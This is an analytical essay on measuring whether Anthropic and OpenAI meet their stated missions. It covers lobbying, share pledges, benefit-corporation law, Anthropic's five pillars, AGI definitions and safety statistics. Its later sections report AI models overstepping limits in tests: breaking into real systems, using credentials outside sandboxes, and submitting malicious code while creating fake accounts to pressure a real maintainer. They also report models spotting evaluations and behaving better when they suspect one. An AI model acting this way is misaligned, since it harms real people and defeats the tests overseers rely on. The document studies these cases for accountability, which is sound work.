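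Influence on law is easier to observe because legislators and lobbyists leave drafts. One would compare the final law with what would probably have passed without the company, and ask whether the difference made people safer. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. But the bill's sponsors included Encode, a small advocacy group that Calvin worked for, so a group doesn't need a frontier model to influence AI law. Unlike Encode, Anthropic could offer a leading developer's word that it was able to comply.

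Access to legislators can also lead to worse laws. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's head of federal affairs says the company drafted a federal bill because policymakers wanted to see its ideas as legislation. Mowshowitz thinks the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nvidia told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic was lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Nvidia had its own interest in the matter, since Anthropic supported export controls that limit where Nvidia can sell chips.

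The test of Anthropic's safety research is whether other developers use its methods, and whether researchers without a frontier model could have found them anyway. A method that only Anthropic uses may make Claude safer, but not other developers' models.

All these benefits have to be weighed against any speeding up of the race. Evidence of this would include rivals' plans showing that they brought forward a release, bought more compute or cut testing short because of Anthropic. Release dates alone aren't enough evidence, because a rival that launches a model a week after Claude must have started training it much earlier.

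CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some rivals' safety practices. The essay's main objection is to the plan CA23 attributes to Anthropic, which is to get ahead, then pause and use the lead for safety research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, so a rival could catch up before researchers had solved much.

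A company could also say in advance what would make it give up its place at the frontier. To Zarkesh, the bar for any decision that risked the company falling behind seemed very high. But in the same letter, he credits Anthropic with delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety. Those decisions are stronger evidence for Amodei's position than popular safety features, since a company that only wanted to win would have little reason to make them.

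### Shares pledged to public causes

Some AI companies tie charitable money to their valuation. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge. Together these commitments cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

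At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares was worth about $75 billion and 20% about $300 billion. The 5% would have been worth about $68 billion at the low on 24 November and $108 billion ten days later.

The extra 2% steps would make the fund grow faster than the company. Suppose the company's baseline value is $1 trillion and the fund holds $50 billion of it. If the company's value rises by 50% twice, to $2.25 trillion, and the board adds shares both times, the fund will own 9%, or about $203 billion. The fund's value will have quadrupled while the company's slightly more than doubled.

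A pledge is an input, and its benefit depends on who eventually receives the money. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and when it announced the plan, it had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its support, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes. It did rule out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. An IPO adviser quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Announces 'Public Benefit Fund', Committing 5% of Its Shares* (2026) thought the announcement also helped Anthropic's image a month before the listing.

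A separate nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns shares in OpenAI and controls it by appointing its board. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Later funding rounds will have reduced its percentage unless it bought or received more shares.

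These stakes give the public a claim on the companies' success, but they don't remove the conflict in the example of the two plans. If charities owned 20% of that developer, the risky plan would bring them $17.6 billion more on average than the safe one, while the expected harm to everyone else would still be $500 billion. A foundation with 26% would expect an extra $23 billion from the risky plan, even if its job was to stop the company from choosing it. Safety groups that hope for donations from AI companies' shareholders have a similar problem, because criticism that lowers the share price could reduce their funding.

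## Success at a stated mission

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written a public purpose into their charters, the legal documents that define what a company is for and who controls it. Other technology companies have made looser promises. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

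### What the law requires

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter to explain to Ortutay how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. When Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter in 2022, its directors might have thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. But he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that turning him down would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

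Delaware law doesn't set how much weight each interest should get. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and make a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. Suppose a board can release a model now or give up $10 billion of sales to test it for three more months. A court would probably accept either choice if the directors had looked into the risk.

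Two companies with similar missions can do opposite things. When Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms in February 2026, OpenAI signed its own agreement. OpenAI said that a good future needs close cooperation between AI laboratories and government, and that its contract had stronger guardrails than the one Anthropic had been negotiating. Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) concludes that legal form was not a constraint in this case. OpenAI faced more pressure from its customers, as iPhone uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295%.

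Only shareholders can sue a company for getting the balance wrong, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Before Anthropic listed, 2% of its shares would have cost well over $10 billion. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, so a small group of investors could now bring a case. Winning would still be hard, because they would have to show that the directors had been careless or plainly unreasonable, or had a conflict of interest.

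A Delaware public benefit corporation must give its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, reports facts based on those standards and assesses whether the company met the objectives. The law does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. A board could measure progress by the number of safety papers its staff publish, and report success even if nobody used them.

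A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024, which the press discovered more than a year later.

### Who can enforce the mission

Anthropic relies mainly on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and no trustee has a financial stake in it. The trustees therefore lose no money personally if a safety decision lowers the share price.

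The trust's power comes from its role in choosing the board. Ortutay reports that it elects three of the seven directors, while shareholders elect another three in a vote where the founders hold 50.1%. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. Anthropic describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board, which is true if one counts the seventh. But if the trustees lost confidence in all four, they could replace only three without the founders' cooperation. Gadinis adds that the trust has no say in everyday decisions.

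The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI, which formally gives it stronger control, but the two boards had nearly the same members when the company restructured in October 2025.

OpenAI has outside supervisors that Anthropic lacks. State attorneys general oversee charities, and those of California and Delaware set conditions before allowing OpenAI's restructuring. The foundation must give them 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a material loss of its own rights. On safety and security, Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission, rather than balance it against shareholders' returns as usual. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, but the Grunin Center found nothing in the agreements about which metrics to report, how to choose them, or what outside benchmark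 to compare them with.

### Anthropic's five pillars

Anthropic's charter originally promised to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to documents that Willison (2026) quotes. Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit, but neither phrase specifies a measurable result.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) makes the charter more specific by dividing it into five "pillars". Anthropic plans to publish one every year, which is more often and more openly than Delaware requires. The definitions in the table below follow the web page that introduces the report, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*. Anthropic did not write the last column, which gives examples of results that would count as failure.

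| Pillar | What Anthropic would count as success | A result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical safety | Developers can build and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | A model passes its safety checks and then causes such harm |
| 2. Safety as universal practice | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, with norms and regulation behind them | A leading developer skips safeguards and faces no penalty |
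| 3. Democracy and stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace | A democratic government uses AI to spy on its citizens |
| 4. Prosperity | AI brings unprecedented growth that lets every person pursue a good life | Output grows quickly while typical incomes fall |
| 5. Shared benefits | Large benefits and new opportunities reach people everywhere | Most of the gains stay in a few rich countries |

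All five definitions describe outcomes for the whole world. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, accepts in her foreword that the company directly controls only some of them, and the examples she gives are mostly outputs.

**Technical safety.** The foreword's most relevant example is that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. That figure measures output. The number of flaws that software makers fixed before anyone exploited them would come closer to measuring the outcome, which is attacks prevented.

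Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a better test. In February 2026, the company set out to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks, ways of getting past a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the system had to do at least as well as the combined outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people to find jailbreaks. Anthropic said in advance how it would compare the two and that it was only moderately confident of succeeding. It declared the goal met in October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards that had run from April to September.

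This goal could have failed in public, because the outsiders could have won. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and finding more jailbreaks makes people safer only if the company then blocks them. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", so missing one would have had few consequences.

Outside evidence on the whole pillar is less favourable. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the current risk was probably low but called Anthropic's analysis "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

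People don't agree on whether some figures should rise or fall. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Nathan Calvin's list of worrying facts about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, says that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks. A higher share could mean faster safety research or weaker human control. Such a figure can't show failure until the company says what level would be too high.

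**Safety as universal practice.** Anthropic has made two donations, totaling $40 million, to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says the money can't be used to elect candidates. The donations are an input, and California's SB 53, a law that Anthropic's support helped to pass, is an output. The outcome would be developers taking precautions they would otherwise have skipped.

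Because the definition includes the word "everywhere", one reckless developer is enough for failure, but deciding whose failure it was would be much harder. Anthropic's current safety policy separates what the company will do alone from what it only recommends for the industry, which is reasonable because the company can't command its rivals. A report on this pillar should therefore show separately how far Anthropic followed its own recommendations and how far other developers did.

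**Democracy and stability.** Whether democracies lead in AI depends on the test. The best Chinese developer was close behind Anthropic on the Intelligence Index in July, but far behind on FrontierCode 2.0. Anthropic could pick whichever test suited it unless it had named one in advance.

This pillar also fits the company's commercial interests unusually well. Any sale that helps Anthropic stay ahead of a Chinese rival can count as progress, and so can a sale by OpenAI. The second half of the definition, about how democracies use AI, is a better test of the mission because meeting it can cost the company money. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance counts in its favour, but OpenAI reached an agreement with the same department, so the refusal did not by itself determine what the government could do.

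**Prosperity.** According to the foreword, Claude designed protein binders from scratch. These small proteins attach to a chosen target, and a specialist usually takes weeks or months to design them for each target. The designs are an early step in drug development, and many promising molecules never become medicines.

The World Health Organization's Africa office provides an example closer to an outcome. During an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it used Claude to produce its situation report in under an hour, a task that had taken up to a day. Officials could send staff or supplies sooner if they had been waiting for the report, but if they read it at the same meeting every morning, the change saved only the writers' time.

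These cases can't show whether AI has brought "unprecedented economic growth". World output grew by more than 6% in some years of the 1960s and 1970s, so growth would have to exceed those rates, and Anthropic would be only one of many causes. A case study can show how Claude might contribute, but a company that selects its own cases will leave out the projects that failed. Publishing results for every health project above a certain size would prevent that.

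**Shared benefits.** Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The foreword quotes several, including a worker in Colombia who had time to cook with their mother. A country counts towards the 159 even if only a handful of people there answered. The survey also left out everyone who doesn't use Claude, and those are the people the benefits most need to reach.

Anthropic has published more useful figures elsewhere. In September 2025, it reported that people in Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as expected from the size of the country's working-age population, and people in Nigeria about 0.2 times as much. If that gap grew, the pillar would be failing as measured by use, whatever individual users said. Usage is still only an output, since a Nigerian business could use Claude every day and earn no more than before.

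Anthropic gives its trustees two pages of closing commentary before the appendix. But the trustees elect some of the directors responsible for the results, and their commentary appears in a document that Anthropic publishes, so it can't replace an audit. It would be most useful if the trustees named a pillar on which the company had fallen short and said what they would do if that continued.

### Effort, results and risk

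The experts Ortutay interviewed were more worried about who chooses the measure than about false statements. They said Anthropic has wide leeway in how it judges whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks people in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe they are doing good and still not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

Kreps thinks the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. When Anthropic announced its charitable fund, it said that most of its mission work, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". A company that cared only about profit might do much of the same work. That makes the work weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if public benefit and profit conflicted, though no less valuable to the people it helps.

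NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei saying on the day of the listing that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start. Oliver Hart, the economist who argued that companies should serve their shareholders' wider welfare, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Neither Amodei's claim nor the accusation measures how much safer the company has made people.

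Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes a related objection, that the company's disclosures about public benefit describe "effort rather than results". This is fair for the donations and the research spending. It is less fair for the Ebola reports and the software flaws, where the effort did produce results, even if Anthropic hasn't tracked whether they made people healthier or reduced attacks.

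Chakravorti's larger complaint is that the report and the prospectus both leave out the harm to other people. About 30% of the prospectus deals with risks, but only risks to shareholders. He proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering the harm its products could do to everyone else. On work, for example, it would state who checks the AI's decisions and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. According to Chakravorti, the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.

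As a starting point, he offers a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on one, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. Claude caused none of these harms, so Anthropic could reasonably object to answering for them. But it could use them as a checklist and report whether anything similar has happened to its own customers or contractors.

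A statement like this would fill an important gap, because a public benefit report that lists only benefits is like accounts that list only revenue. The main difficulty is that the company would still write it, and would know more about the harms it had chosen to look for, so a developer that investigated thoroughly could look worse than one that didn't.

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". He told Ortutay that the company's stock market listing might supply some of it, since many more people will now ask the company questions and it will want investors to trust its answers. This scrutiny will probably work better for risks that could hurt the share price than for slow harm to people who own no shares.

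### OpenAI's mission and a $100 billion milestone

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and has had to describe its mission in its annual tax filings. In the first version, for 2016, it promised to share its plans and capabilities openly, but it had dropped that promise by 2018. In the filing for 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of any need to generate a financial return. In the filing for 2024, OpenAI removed the references to safety and financial return and described its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

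OpenAI had used the newer wording since 2018 in its charter, which also discusses safety at length. The foundation and the company must both still follow the charter's principles. Even so, dropping the phrase about financial return removed a standard by which outsiders could have judged a company that was raising money on a promise of profit.

Judging success at the mission now depends on what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. An assessor would have to decide which kinds of work count, how to weight them, and whether a system that needs occasional help is autonomous.

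Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, had a practical reason to want a more precise definition of AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so OpenAI could have ended its access by announcing that AGI had arrived. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profit its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

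This definition served to prevent a contract dispute, and OpenAI never adopted it as its mission. It has advantages as a contract term, because accountants can measure profit and OpenAI could not have met the test just by announcing that it had. But it is a poor measure of intelligence or of benefit to humanity. A fairly simple chatbot with enough advertising might earn $100 billion, while a system that could do nearly any job might earn nothing if OpenAI gave it away or rivals sold the same thing at cost. OpenAI currently makes a loss. Even with annual revenue of $50 billion and a profit margin of 20%, it would take ten years to earn $100 billion.

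OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. A panel can consider what a system does, which profit doesn't measure. But a panel's decision is harder to predict, since two panels might disagree, and billions of dollars for each company would have depended on it.

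In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended their deal again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a fixed total. Most of the money at stake no longer depends on whether AGI has arrived, so OpenAI's best-known milestone has no agreed test with large commercial consequences. Even a verified AGI would complete only half of the mission, because someone would still have to show that it benefited all of humanity.

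### When a company fails and its method survives

A company's mission can succeed after the company has failed. Suppose a developer called Larch invents a way to monitor AI agents that reduces a developer's chance of a serious incident from 4% a year to 1%. Five rivals copy it. Larch spends too much on computing power, loses its customers and goes bankrupt after three years.

Larch's investors lose everything, and its employees' options are worthless. Rankings by valuation or revenue no longer include it. But as long as the rivals use its method, together they have 0.15 fewer serious incidents a year on average (five companies times three percentage points).

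How much of that was due to Larch depends on what would have happened without it. If a university would have published the same method two years later, Larch prevented 0.3 incidents on average. The figure is 0.075 if someone else was only six months behind, and 1.5 if nobody would have found the method for ten years. Larch's contribution varies by a factor of 20 across these cases, although its rivals' behaviour is the same in all three.

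The carmaker Volvo, for example, introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, which has saved a great many lives, and let other manufacturers use the design. But two American inventors had patented a different three-point belt in 1955. Volvo deserves credit for improving the design, fitting it as standard and sharing it, but not for every life that three-point belts have saved, because some version might well have spread without Volvo.

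Larch may also have done harm. Its own systems carried a 1% annual risk for three years, or 0.03 expected incidents. Suppose competition from Larch also led each of its five rivals to release dangerous models a year early, before the monitoring method was ready. At 4% each, that adds 0.2. If the university was two years behind, Larch prevented 0.3 expected incidents and added 0.23, for a net reduction of 0.07. If it had sped up its rivals by more than about 16 months, it would have made the world less safe despite inventing a method that everyone adopted.

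*What could be more topical on the EAF*, an essay about Anthropic's plan for doing good, asks the company's staff how they would learn that they should stop working there. Larch's staff would have faced the same problem. They could see rivals adopting their method, which was good news, but not the university's unpublished work or the release dates their rivals would otherwise have chosen.

Researchers could narrow the range by checking how far independent work on the same idea had got when Larch published, and by comparing incidents at developers that adopted the method early and late. They could also look at what rivals did after Larch went bankrupt. Rivals that kept the method probably thought it worth having. If they quietly dropped it, competition from Larch had been keeping it in place, and much of the benefit would have ended with the company. Creditors might also sell Larch's models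 to a less careful buyer, which would count against Larch.

Several organisations can each claim full credit for the same success. If a safety law passes only because both a developer and a campaign group support it, each can truthfully say that the law would have failed without its support. A donor deciding whom to fund can use either claim, but adding the claims together to measure the good the industry has done would count the law twice.

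### Writing down the steps

A company can make claims about its mission easier to check by writing down each step between what it does and the change it wants. Before the results are in, it needs to predict what will happen at each step and say what result would prove the prediction wrong.

One case in Anthropic's foreword would suit this kind of assessment well. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762, or about 29%, had given birth with a health worker present. So far, the work has raised a useful question about this gap, which the team is investigating. Some of the women may not have given birth yet, or may have done so at a hospital whose records the dashboards didn't cover.

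Suppose the team wanted to show that the dashboards made births safer. It could write down these steps, with invented targets:

| Step | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude copies the registers correctly | Fewer than 2% of entries are wrong | Staff check a random sample by hand |
| Clinics act on the dashboards | Most clinics contact women before their due date | Clinics' call and visit records |
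| More women give birth with a health worker | The share rises at least 3 points more than in clinics without dashboards | The team chooses at random which clinics get dashboards first |
| Claude adds something that other tools would not | The rise is larger than with ordinary software | A third random group of clinics gets dashboards made without Claude |

Suppose the share starts at 29% in all the clinics. A year later it is 37% in clinics with Claude's dashboards, 36% in those with ordinary software and 33% in those with neither. Someone who compared only before and after would credit Claude with 8 points, or 480 of every 6,000 births. But the share also rose 4 points in clinics with no dashboards, perhaps because of a new road or a government campaign. The dashboards account for the other 4 points, or 240 births. Claude's contribution over ordinary software is 1 point, or 60 births, and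 with few clinics even that could be chance.

The third prediction would have come true, and the fourth would be in doubt. That would be good for the women and for the International Rescue Committee, which could carry on with whichever tool was cheaper. But it would be much weaker evidence for Anthropic's mission than the first comparison suggested.

The steps also show where to look when the outcome doesn't improve. If clinics never opened the dashboards, a more capable model would not help. If they phoned every woman and the share stayed at 29%, the obstacle might be the cost of transport.

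Nobody can randomly assign AI laws to countries, so most of Anthropic's second pillar will never get a test this clean. The company could still say what it expects its $40 million to change, in which bills and by what date. That would also show how uncertain the result is. For example, a donation may help only if the campaign reaches legislators, they change a bill, the bill passes and developers then behave differently. If each step has an even chance of following from the last, the plan has a 1 in 16 chance of working.

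## What success at safety would look like

When an AI company calls itself safe, it may mean that its staff take precautions, that its models behave well in tests, that little has gone wrong so far, that the remaining danger is small, or that it has made other developers safer. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, and each claim needs different evidence.

| Sense of "safe" | Evidence for it | What it can miss |
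|---|---|---|
| Careful practices | Staff follow the company's safety rules, and safeguards work when someone tests them | Dangers the rules did not foresee |
| Well-behaved models in tests | Models rarely cheat, deceive or break limits | Different behaviour in real use |
| Few incidents | A thorough search finds few harmful or unauthorised acts | Disasters too rare to have happened yet |
| Low residual risk | The harm still likely after safeguards is small, counting both its chance and its size | How long this will stay true |
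| Contributions to others' safety | Other developers adopt the company's methods | Danger from the company itself |

Anthropic's safety record in 2026 was mixed. The company disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. But METR agreed in October that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, and Anthropic published detailed accounts of the break-ins that other developers could learn from.

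Careful practices also don't guarantee low risk, because more capable models can do more harm. The developer with the best safeguards may still be more dangerous than a laboratory that takes no precautions but trains only weak, fairly harmless models.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a developer has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster every year, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of *n* years without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible risk after a clean record to be the value of *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time, which they call the 95% upper bound. This is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

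After ten years without an incident, the upper bound on the annual risk is roughly 30% (26% without the approximation). Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 years without an incident, or 60 such years from each of five developers.

A developer with no risk at all would also have ten clean years, so the bound isn't a best guess. But a clean record hardly helps to tell a careful developer from a careless one. If the careful one has a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and the careless one 1%, their chances of a clean decade are 99% and 90%. Someone who initially thought a developer equally likely to be either would be 52% sure that it was the careful one after ten clean years.

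Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays the same. AI developers replace their models with more capable ones several times a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe capabilities that are also getting harder to measure. Suppose the chance of disaster starts at 1 in 2,000 and doubles every year. The developer then has a 57% chance of avoiding disaster for ten years, but if it does, its risk in the eleventh year is 51%.

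Developers are also not independent of one another. If five companies train similar models in similar ways for two years without an incident, their ten company-years are weaker evidence of safety than ten separate trials would be, because a flaw they all share could show up in all five at once.

### Counting incidents

There are more small incidents to count than disasters, but the number a company reports also depends on how much people use its models, how hard it looks for incidents and how much it chooses to publish.

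Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found its four break-ins in stages. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a test) and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious.

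If Anthropic had stopped after the first search, its record would have looked better. The wider search is reassuring, though when Claude reads a transcript, it might miss the same things another Claude model missed during the test.

Outsiders can also learn of an incident months late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics in June. The authorities learned of it only in September, so anyone comparing developers in August would have left it out.

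People can also disagree about what counts as one incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 in July and reported a single incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 test runs. Both descriptions are accurate, so a league table could use either.

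Such a table puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that discloses its problems would look less safe than a rival that had the same problems and said nothing. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts that it could have kept quiet, including training on misaligned behaviour while making a production model and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

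When comparing companies' incident counts, how much their agents are used matters as much as how honestly the companies report. Suppose Company A's agents work for a million hours and cause 20 incidents, of which it finds and reports 16. Company B's agents work for 100,000 hours and cause 10 incidents, of which it reports 2. A has reported eight times as many incidents as B, but its agents cause only a fifth as many per hour.

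Dividing the number of incidents by hours of use would correct part of this. To correct for missed incidents, a company could plant fake ones in its logs and see how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 8 out of 10 and also find 16 real incidents, the company could estimate that about 20 real ones occurred. That estimate would be too low if real incidents were harder to spot than the planted ones, which is likely when a model is trying to hide what it did.

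### Why good behaviour in tests can mislead

Developers can test a model before an incident occurs by giving it an opportunity to break the rules and watching what it does. One common test uses a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with deliberate weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

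That looks like a big improvement, but the newer model may also be better at recognising a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended).

The two figures come from different tests, but combining them shows how large the problem could be. If a model suspected a test in 96% of scenarios and always behaved well in those, an overall misbehaviour rate of 3.1% would mean that it misbehaved in more than three quarters of the other 4%, which it took to be real (3.1 divided by 4). The overall rate would also be 3.1% if the model's suspicions made no difference and it misbehaved at that rate in every kind of scenario.

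Looking only at the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion would help, but only about 40 of 1,000 runs would qualify. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, the 3/*n* rule would still allow a misbehaviour rate of up to 7.5%. A model can also suspect a test without writing that down.

Anthropic accepts that the model's suspicions of being tested make its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Other developers have the same problem. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and unrealistic data or tool responses can give a test away (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). When models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in October, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the reason was training or awareness of the tests (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake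 Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

AISI's July incident is a good reason not to excuse bad behaviour by a model that believes it is being tested, even though a model that thinks everyone involved is simulated may not mean to hurt anybody. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had given the model internet access. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. The attack did no harm.

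In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulated copies. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that is willing to do damage whenever it can persuade itself that nothing is real is safe only if it is never wrong about that.

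### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An estimate of residual risk has to account for test results, what a model could do if it tried, and whether anything would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines these into a formal argument about its models as of 15 July. In the part on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February.

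Anthropic's case rests on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The company also says it could be wrong, because models' abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as the models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

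In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed whether Anthropic was right about this risk and whether its report showed that it was. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication but did not ask for any redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The argument from limited capability gets weaker with every release, whereas safeguards that work may keep working for the next model, at least for a while.

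The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's method would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Suppose such a method returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who was already 80% sure that the risk was low should be only 84% sure after reading a careful report of nearly 200 pages that concludes it is low.

Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the internal report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

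METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier report, from February, which claimed there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests of the model.

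A company can therefore be right about its risk without having shown it. METR's agreement matters most for judging how dangerous the models are today, while its objections matter more for deciding whether to trust the company's next assessment.

Comparing residual risk across companies requires asking the same question of each. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside a company might operate outside its control.

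In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who investigates AI companies for METR, doubts that the field is ready to certify anyone. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to game it. She would rather companies and investigators published far more of the underlying evidence. Rivals learn about each other's safety work mostly from public reports, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult, and Cotra thinks these reports usually lack the detail needed to copy a method. A reasonable test of a company's contribution to others' safety is whether a rival could repeat its work.

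### Warning signs before harm occurs

Incident counts rise only after something has gone wrong. A leading indicator changes earlier, while there is still time to act.

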